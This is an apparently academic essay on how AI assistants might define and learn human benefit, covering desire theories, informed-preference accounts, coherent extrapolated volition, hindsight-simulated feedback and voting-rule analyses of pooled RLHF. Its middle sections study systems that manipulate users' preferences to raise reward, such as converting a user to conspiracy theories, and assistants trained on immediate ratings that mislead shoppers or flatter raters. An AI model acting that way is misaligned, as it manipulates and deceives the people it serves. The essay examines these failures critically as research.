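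Heathwood admits that people can choose things that don't genuinely attract them, so attraction is harder to measure than choice. His defence therefore gives up the theory's main advantage for economists. Russell's third principle still allows a machine to learn about attraction from behaviour in a broad sense, including what people say and how they react. But the machine would have to distinguish eagerness from duty and habit, and a log of clicks doesn't record which of these led to each click.

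### Wants that shrink to fit

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing why. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls the resulting preferences *adaptive preferences*. His model is the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

Sen argued that people who have long lived in poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems realistic, so a measure based on desires will understate how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in an Andhra Pradesh village with no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation, because they knew no other way to live.

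A desire theorist can answer that these women still had plenty of frustrated desires. Hunger and illness are unpleasant even to people who expect nothing better, and clean water would have satisfied wants they already had. This answer works less well the more completely a person has adapted. If someone has stopped wanting an education, the theory implies that its absence doesn't frustrate her, although she might still gain from acquiring the desire and satisfying it. Heathwood would not discount her remaining desires merely because they had an objectionable origin. He says that a man who buys a gadget after watching late-night infomercials is better off for it if he could afford it and is still glad to own it when it arrives.

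A user who has never had good medical care may not ask for it, and an assistant that learns from requests will then infer that she doesn't want it. An assistant could also cause such adaptation by gradually teaching users to expect less.

### When the system can change the wants

In the basic assistance game, the human's preferences are assumed to be fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption. It begins with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it goes against something she wanted. And if its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health,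 because she is easier to satisfy when she doesn't feel guilty.

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that scores what happens. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

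- the next state and the next θ both depend on the current state, the current θ and the action;
- the reward for a step is R_θ(state, action, next state), so two versions of the same person can score the same step differently.

They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which θ to judge policies by.

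In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob hates this content and scores it at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it at +100. If the system stops showing it to him, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that the system scores each step by Bob's reaction at the time, then adds up the scores. Showing him conspiracy theories for two steps gives −100 + 100 = 0, for three steps 100, and for ten steps 800. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If changing the person yields a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves her as she was,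 a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

Bob's case is uncomfortably close to the desire theory itself. Heathwood's 2005 formula adds up satisfactions according to what the person wants at the time each one occurs. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective "real-time reward" and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimize something like it, with clicks as the reward.

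Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, because the first step brings a loss of 100, but it wouldn't protect everyone. Clickbait gets a strong reaction immediately and erodes a user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column of this table shows what each implies for Bob if he starts in his natural state and the system runs for more than two steps.

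| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | converted | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | converted | ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | left alone | can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | left alone | gives up on helping him improve on that path |
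| Constrained real-time | Bob as he is, but the system may not alter how his wants develop | left alone | may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Bob as he is, one step at a time | left alone | still chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | one version that the designers pick | depends on the pick | designers must know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | every version he could become | left alone | may allow only inaction |

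Using initial reward fails in two ways, although a system that ignores Bob's future opinions seems to have no incentive to manipulate them. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. Second, it can push someone into a life he will hate. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it and score each step at −10. A system that follows Derek's original preferences makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one.

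The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own. A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome, which might include good teaching. But any one version can veto a policy, and in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies.

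Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can insist on help that is unambiguously good and risk building systems that do very little, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting that wrong. They can't make this decision using mathematics alone. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same, but many people will approve of the influence.

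These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The formal model also needs a baseline of "doing nothing", which is hard to define for an assistant that someone already uses every day. Still, better data would not remove the difficulty, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows every version of the person's preferences and how they change. They also suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it. An assistant can then get a higher rating by persuading or flattering the rater, which is one way to understand sycophancy.

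*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral preferences shift over time. It proposes that an AI system should ideally follow a change that reflects well-formed preferences, and might ignore one that departs from what a person decided after considering all the information. Developers would therefore need to know why someone changed her mind, and her choices alone may not show that. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that alignment aimed only at satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

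A desire theorist can respond to Bob's case in two ways. One is to count his desires about his own desires, such as a wish not to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues note that their model represents such wishes only indirectly and that representing them explicitly might help. But the converted Bob may also have desires about his desires, and he wants to stay as he is. The other response is to accept that a contented, converted Bob is better off, as Heathwood's remarks about the infomercial suggest, but to say that the system was still wrong to convert him. This is consistent, because a theory of well-being does not by itself determine how anyone may treat people, but the rule protecting Bob then has to come from somewhere else.

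## Benefit as getting what one would want if better informed

Heathwood deals with Dana's forgotten bonus by adding up the desires she will actually have over the coming weeks. Many other philosophers hold the informed wants account, which replaces her actual desire with the one she would have if better informed.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, considered defining a person's good as whatever he would desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Scholars dispute whether he accepted this definition. In 1979 Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts her desires with the facts. If Dana's urge to send the fierce letter faded once she had pictured the missing 4,000 euros a few times, Brandt would call it irrational. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction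 Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes Harsanyi, who counted the preferences people would have with all the relevant information and in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as malice, so Dana's wish to hurt her manager would not count. This exclusion goes beyond correcting errors, and some theorists reject it because what is good for a person need not be morally good.

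The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the need for this correction with the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay, but he has no idea what the other two lives are like, so his choice is poor evidence about which life would be best for him. An informed-wants theorist asks what he would choose if he knew what those lives were like.

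### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton's paper "Moral Realism" (1986) contains the version that most later writers discuss. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the key passage, which applies to Dana as follows:

1. Take Dana as she is tonight, angry and unaware of the bonus.
2. Imagine Dana-plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no mistakes in choosing means to her ends, and knows everything about Dana's body, mind, circumstances and history.
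3. Ask Dana-plus what she would want Dana to want if she were in Dana's actual position.

Railton's third step makes Dana-plus an adviser to avoid the conditional fallacy, in which the imagined improvement changes what the theorist wanted to find out about. A simpler theory that asked what Dana-plus wants for herself would commit this fallacy. Dana-plus already remembers the bonus and has no use for a reminder, so the simpler theory would imply that a reminder does Dana no good.

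Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that my informed self cannot want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, so she can only recommend what I could sensibly come to want given the information she could reliably convey to me. In the same way, an assistant that simply refused to write the letter tonight would give Dana no reason to wait. Reply B gives her that reason along with the letter.

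It is also unclear whether fulfilling the adviser's wish benefits Dana if Dana never comes to share it. Suppose the monk would love gardening if he understood it, but he still wants to stay. Moving him to the garden satisfies no desire he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that a theory on which the move still benefits him is really an objective theory of the good, which uses hypothetical desires only to discover what the goods are.

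Full information also doesn't guarantee sensible desires. The same entry describes John Rawls's case of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that, if she is informed and has no neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her. Others think the case refutes the view that a person benefits from getting what she would want if better informed.

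### Problems with knowing everything

Dana-plus needs to know, among other things, what it is like to live in a certain way, and a written description may not convey that. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable, largely because of such facts. If the monk's adviser learns by living each life in turn, he brings his memories of the monastery to the garden, so he doesn't find out what gardening is like for someone without them. If he instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, he has to compare the lives from a single point of view, and some may look worse from there than they did to the person living them. Connie Rosati similarly questioned in 1995 whether one person could hold all these perspectives at once.

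The order in which an adviser learns the facts may matter too. One who first learns how lonely old gardeners get may never come to like gardening, while one who begins with a good harvest may later give the loneliness little weight. Both end up with the same facts but different wants, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

The adviser may also be too different from the person to show what is good for them. Fumagalli quotes Don Loeb's remark that it is hard to see how the motivations of a fully informed counterpart so unlike the actual person bear on that person's good. Sobel adds that someone used to perfect knowledge might find an ordinary human life so limited that he would want it to end.

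These objections are less damaging if the account doesn't have to rank every possible life. Nearly any order of learning would lead Dana to prefer the letter with the warning, so the account can count B as better and leave the choice between monastery and garden open. A theorist could also imagine several informed versions of the monk and let them vote, though someone would then have to decide which versions vote and how much each vote counts. Neither reply makes the adviser less alien, which a theorist can do only by reducing how much the adviser has to know.

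### Does wanting make it good?

*Ideal Decisions* (2005) accepts that what a person would choose if fully informed and rational is probably what is best for them. It asks whether the option is best for them because they would choose it, or whether they would choose it because it is best for them. The question adapts one from Plato's *Euthyphro*, about whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious.

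The philosopher David Enoch illustrates the difficulty with a watch. We check its batteries because we want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Dana's wants make things good for her, why correct them before consulting them? The natural answer is that a well-informed person is better at detecting what is good for her. But then her informed wants matter only because they are evidence of what is good for her.

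A desire theorist can explain ordinary mistakes. Dana already wants to pay her rent, and losing the bonus would frustrate that want, so she can correct her plan by her own standards, without appealing to a good independent of her wants. *On the limits of idealized values* reaches roughly this modest view. It accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give the attitudes of hypothetical beings, but it denies that an idealised self sets a privileged standard for them to approximate. This explanation works less well for the monk, since learning about gardening might change what he wants for its own sake. If the new want has more authority than the old one, something other than his present wants has to explain why.

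### Fumagalli's lower standard

Fumagalli distinguishes people's actual preferences from the informed ones they can form using accurate information and careful judgement, and from the ideal ones they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He calls the account of benefit based on ideal preferences untenable and defends the one based on informed preferences, which only have to be reasonably accurate and consistent. How much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. The objections from Sobel, Rosati and Loeb mostly don't apply to this account, because it doesn't need an adviser who has lived every possible life.

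Robert Sugden and other economists object that we have no reason to think people have an inner rational self with consistent preferences. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't need one, and illustrates this with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Their method counts one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice changes with some feature of the situation that has no bearing on her welfare, the method doesn't settle which option is better for her, unless she made a demonstrable mistake, meaning that she misunderstood her options despite having the information and would otherwise have chosen differently.

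If Dana chooses A only when she has forgotten the bonus in her own contract, an analyst can discard that choice. If she remembers the bonus both times and still chooses A at midnight and B at breakfast, the analyst cannot rank the two options. Similarly, someone who would pay 2 euros for a product under one description and 5 euros under another has a willingness to pay of somewhere between 2 and 5 euros.

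Hausman and McPherson, among others, object that preferring something never makes it better for a person, however well informed the preference is. Fumagalli answers that well-informed and consistent preferences tend to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than ill-informed ones do, and that every theory of welfare faces disputed cases. This reply is the weakest part of his defence. If we can measure the payoffs without looking at preferences, they look like an independent standard of welfare, and preferences are again only evidence of what is good for a person. If we can't, the claim that informed preferences do better is hard to test. His examples are mostly of people failing to achieve their own goals, which is also where the desire theorist's answer to Enoch works best. Most of the requests an assistant gets may concern the user's own goals in this way.

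### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

The simplest way to make someone better informed about a choice is to let her see how it turns out. A customer who has just spoken to a shopping assistant can only guess whether the television it recommended will suit her, and the assistant can influence that guess. Once she has the television at home, she can see whether it suits her.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones is hard to justify. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate consequences in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). After a conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a second model, the "world model", generates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution. The judge rates the assistant only after seeing this outcome. The outcome doesn't depend on how the assistant described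 the product, so exaggeration no longer earns a higher rating.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant and online course advice. In each conversation, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the customer could see no features and had to ask. The score for "true utility" was:

- 0 if the customer chose nothing;
- −1 if the choice failed her requirement;
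- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that met the requirement, divided by the price of the one she chose.

A customer who needs an 8K screen and pays 1,250 dollars when the cheapest 8K set costs 1,000 therefore scores 0.8.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small and now dated, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes and acted as the judge. Each kind of advice had 10,000 training comparisons. In the baseline, the same AI judge gave its rating before the outcome was known, which imitated standard RLHF but without human raters.

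In the shopping task, the baseline version of Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71 because customers usually bought the wrong thing. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the assistant's own, much weaker one, true utility was still 0.12. These figures are for online training with a reward model. With DPO, the baseline's true utility was −0.51, and training on hindsight ratings again raised it to 0.18.

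They then recruited 200 people online to shop with versions of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO. Each person rated the chatbot right after deciding. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
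|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular until people learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice and that hindsight ratings can reduce the problem. It is weaker evidence about benefit in general, because Liang and colleagues told the participants what to look for, such as an 8K screen. The study therefore measured whether people met a requirement someone else had given them, and few real decisions have such a clear measure of success. The researchers also acknowledge that one simulated outcome may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages.

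The theory behind the method has a similar limit. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal ones as the evaluator sees further ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and lose 10% of their weight with each step into the future, the maximum error in comparing two assistants falls from about 3.1 when the evaluator sees 10 steps ahead to about 0.05 at 50 steps. But the proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system converts Bob to conspiracy theories. Hindsight ratings would not have protected him, because he approves of the change afterwards.

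### Modelling mistakes and asking again

Another approach is to infer informed wants from flawed choices by estimating a person's wants and errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two, so any such method has to assume which kinds of error are possible.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) makes these assumptions explicit for AI agents playing games about shared resources. One set of parameters describes how much an agent values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Another describes how it falls short of pursuing those values, for instance by discounting the future, planning only one round ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random. An agent may take too much from a common pool because it is greedy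 or because it is short-sighted, and its behaviour across many rounds can help to show which.

The experimenters used written personas to give the agents 24 different sets of priorities and fitted the model to three games. Allowing for these errors improved the model's predictions of choices not used to fit it, and a model fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the agents played. The inferred priorities broadly matched the personas, with some divergences. The experimenters could check this match because they knew what they had told each agent to value. Nobody has a comparable record of what Dana values, so the study is a proof of concept and does not show that the method recovers human wants.

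For people, it may be simpler to ask again under better conditions. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) were willing to revise them once they noticed the circle. He also lists other evidence, including factual questions that check whether someone understood her options and eye-tracking data that show whether she looked at all of them. An assistant could do something similar by telling Dana about the bonus, asking when the month ends, and then asking which letter she wants. The long-term mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would add a question about regret some weeks later. Each extra question takes the user's time, and a user who has just asked for a letter may not want to answer several.

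### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends the correction to all of humanity. He proposes that an extremely capable AI should do what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, but only where those wishes agree.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page explains "volition" with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A and his volition is B, so someone who knows where the diamond is and wants to help him should give him B.

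Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* divides the proposal into two parts. Extrapolation means working out what each person would want if she knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, understood herself perfectly and had better self-control. Coherence limits the AI to what most existing people, extrapolated in this way, would want in common. For example, nearly all of them might object to being turned into paperclips while disagreeing about much else.

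Extrapolation has all the problems of Railton's adviser. Fred is an easy case because he wants the diamond both before and after he learns where it is. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical simulation will turn out. With enough knowledge, the hunter might come to share this curiosity and lose interest in being chief, but it is far from obvious that satisfying the curiosity would benefit him as he is now. Yudkowsky's definition also requires the AI to extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish. If that means our present wishes, our ignorance shapes the procedure, and if it means our extrapolated wishes, the AI can't find them without already having the procedure they are supposed to determine.

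Some defenders reply that extrapolation only has to estimate what people value, so it can be useful without being perfect. That is a fair answer to Sobel, whose adviser must never err. But if the thing being estimated is what is really good for people, then their wants are again only evidence of it.

The coherence requirement has different problems. If extrapolated people agree on very little, the AI will do very little, which is at least cautious. If "most" means 60%, the AI may do things that the other 40% would hate even after full reflection. Agreement may also depend on how much shared history the AI imagines, since people who had "grown up farther together" would have influenced one another. More shared history will probably lead to more agreement, and someone has to decide how much the AI should imagine. Arbital presents the proposal as a target only for developers who are extremely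 confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

### Testing a model of a choice nobody has made

A company can record what Dana chooses, and what she chooses after a reminder, but not what she would choose if she were better informed. An AI system can only model that choice, and someone has to check the model against something other than the choice itself.

Developers can at least test small steps towards full information. Suppose a system predicts that 80% of users in Dana's position would switch from A to B if they knew about the bonus. The developer tells a random sample of them, and only 50% switch. Either the system overestimates how much they care about the money, or some of them didn't take in the reminder, and asking them about the contract would help to show which. The developer could also give two groups the same facts in opposite orders. If the groups choose differently,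 there may be no single informed want for the system to learn.

The system under test shouldn't write the reminders, because a persuasive assistant could make its own predictions come true. Liang and colleagues similarly kept the assistant's sales talk out of the simulated outcomes.

Such tests can check only what people want after learning something they can then report back on. A model that correctly predicts how people react to news about bonuses may still be wrong about what the monk would want after thirty years in the garden. Dana may read the warning, show that she understands it, and ask for the fierce letter anyway. The system could still predict that an even better-informed Dana would choose B, but no further test of Dana could confirm it. A developer who accepts that prediction is relying on a view about what is good for her.

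## Benefit as what a group wants together

Even well-informed people can want incompatible things. Dana wants a fierce letter, her colleagues want one that blames nobody, and they would still disagree if they all knew every fact about the bonus. A developer who trains one model for millions of users has to settle many conflicts like this.

It matters whether a group's wants come from a formula or from discussion. A formula combines individual preferences without changing them, as when Dana's colleagues simply vote on the two letters. When people decide jointly, they first exchange reasons, which can change what they want. If the colleagues first hear from Dana what her manager did, some may change their minds before they agree on a letter.

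### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

A majority vote can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one person ranks an assistant's three possible replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever reply the assistant gives, a majority would prefer a different one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns the rankings of a finite group of people, over at least three options, into one collective ranking. He set four conditions:

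- The rule yields a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

No rule satisfies all four conditions, so a developer has to give up at least one, knowingly or not. Relaxing the first is sometimes harmless. If replies can be ordered from mild to fierce, and everyone likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people produces no cycles. Disagreements about politics or religion may not fit on a single scale.

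Arrow's rules use only rankings, which leave out how much people care. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 starts from richer information, namely how people rank lotteries over outcomes. An assistant that writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is such a lottery. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which means that we can assign a number to every outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. He assumed the same of the collective ranking. Finally, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking must treat them as equally good. It follows that the collective ranking maximises a weighted sum:

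collective utility = w₁ × (person 1's utility) + w₂ × (person 2's utility) + …

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify scoring a model by a weighted sum of its users' utilities. But the theorem does not supply the weights, and people can reasonably reject its assumptions. In an objection associated with the economist Peter Diamond, two patients equally need the last appointment. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, but an equally weighted sum gives both procedures the same score.

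A sum of people's utilities also doesn't show how benefits are spread. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first reply, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

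### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Suppose a change to an assistant would make 60 people better off by 1 unit each and 40 people worse off by 5 units each. A majority would vote for it, but the group would be worse off by 140 units overall, because the gains total 60 and the losses total 200.

That sum assumes that one unit means the same for everyone, which expected utility theory doesn't guarantee. If we multiply all of one person's utilities by ten, they still describe the same preferences. If a unit for each of the 40 represented only a tenth as much benefit as a unit for the others, their losses would come to 20 and the change would bring a net gain of 40. Harsanyi's weights therefore mean little until someone decides how to compare one person's utility with another's.

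In everyday life we confidently compare one person's gain with another's loss. Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) describes Donald, who donates 5 dollars for a mosquito net because he is sure that a child in a malarial region will gain far more than he loses. A hedonist can try to explain this judgment by comparing the two people's experiences, and an objective list theorist by comparing their health. A preference-based theory has more trouble because it starts with a separate ranking for each person, and nothing obvious connects the rankings.

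Harsanyi tried to connect different people's preferences through *extended preferences*, which are preferences about being a particular person in a particular situation. Suppose Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. An extended preference might rank being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat above being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. If everyone had the same extended preferences, their shared ranking would show who was better off. Harsanyi believed that informed people would share them. He argued that differences in taste have causes, and that once the description of each life includes those causes, people have no reason left to rank the lives differently.

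Greaves and Lederman reject this argument with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga may know exactly how Neil came to care about money and still prefer an academic's life with an academic's values to a banker's life with a banker's values. Neil prefers the reverse. Even if they both know what caused their preferences, and therefore why they disagree, they can still disagree.

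Greaves and Lederman accept that extended preferences make sense. They argue, though, that someone who wants to build comparisons on them has only unattractive options:

- She can count people as informed and rational in the usual, fairly undemanding way. Olga may then think that even a person with a banker's tastes would be better off as an academic, and a theory that counts her view can end up overruling Neil about his own life.
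- She can require that rational preferences never contradict the facts about who is better off, while still allowing people to disagree. Any disagreement then makes two lives incomparable. One informed person who thinks education is bad for people would be enough to stop us from saying that an educated person is better off than an otherwise similar uneducated one.
- She can require all rational people to agree. The theory then runs in a circle, because a life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

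This seems a strong case against Harsanyi's method, though not against every comparison based on wants. Greaves and Lederman mention two alternatives. One treats strength of desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. The other matches positions in people's rankings, so that Dana's third choice is as good for her as Neil's third choice is for him. Matching positions makes the calculation easy, but the result is hard to believe if Dana's third choice would mildly disappoint her while Neil's would bankrupt him. Developers do something very similar in RLHF when they pool raters' choices.

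### Pooled RLHF is a voting rule

A reward model fitted to many people's comparisons has to turn their disagreements into one score per reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that under certain conditions such a model ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that totals the points each option gets from voters. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her last.

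Suppose three raters rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 2 |

B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, yet A beats B by 3 votes to 2. The Bradley-Terry formula also ranks B first. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when only 40% do. The trained assistant would then write B about 21 times as often as A, given a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and equal starting odds.

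This is because, at the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate has to match its actual one. For B, the predicted rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, which average 70%, as in the table. Raising a reply's score always raises its average predicted win rate, so the reply with the higher actual average win rate must get the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Halpern and colleagues present a version in which some replies may appear more often than others. A reply's Borda score is then the chance that it is preferred to another reply drawn at random according to those frequencies.

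Borda violates Arrow's third condition. If the raters never see C, A wins by 3 to 2, so C changes the order of A and B although nobody ranks it first. C comes directly below B in every ranking, as it might if it were a clumsy paraphrase of B. Language models often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide which replies count as similar.

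Real training often breaks the theorem's conditions, which can change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers keep only the majority's label for each pair. Training then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins both of its contests and ranks first, so discarding the minority labels, which looks like data cleaning, reverses the result.

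Real reward models also can't score each reply independently, because they calculate scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model that is linear in those features can score one reply higher even though every rater prefers the other. The proof doesn't show that this happens often.

Borda's choice of B is a reasonable compromise, since two of the five raters put A last and nobody put B last. But Halpern and colleagues note that this tendency to pick compromises can favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

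### How much benefit a vote can lose

The Borda count treats each step in a ranking as equally important to everyone, so it can miss what matters most to a minority. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts students who need the money.

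Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Comparisons give the right order when opinions vary around the average in the same way for every reply, so the risk is with replies that a few people value enormously. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

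People's mistakes can reveal some of the missing information. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose their worse option more often when they care less. Its rationality parameter, k, is higher when people choose more reliably. Consider the change that gives 60 people 1 each and takes 5 each from 40 people. With k = 1, each of the 60 chooses the change 73% of the time, and each of the 40 chooses it less than 1% of the time. Only about 44% of all choices favour the change, so the pooled data favour the better outcome. With k = 5, people rarely make mistakes, so about 60% of choices favour the change and the pooled data favour the harmful option.

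Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues put every utility between 0 and 1 and assume that each user makes one comparison. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

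(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

This is about 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. At k = 5, even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average.

RLHF does worse, with distortion of at least roughly k when there is no penalty for straying from the reference model. When straying is limited, distortion can grow exponentially in k, and it can be unbounded if the two replies in each comparison are not drawn independently.

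An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible bound. It trains a model whose replies people would choose at least half the time, on average, over those of any rival model. In the five-rater example it always writes A, which beats both other replies. In the three-person cycle it writes each reply a third of the time. But when nobody makes mistakes, it adopts the change that costs 140, because the majority wants it. It has a better guarantee in the worst case, but it doesn't always give a better result.

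Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same model. If half of users want one reply and half want another, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, while a system that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal bound to every group in a list that developers fix in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on human ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of what its best single option would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

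Coffee is an easy case because my cup doesn't affect yours. Dana's letter affects her colleagues too, so giving Dana her favourite draft and showing them a milder one wouldn't solve the problem.

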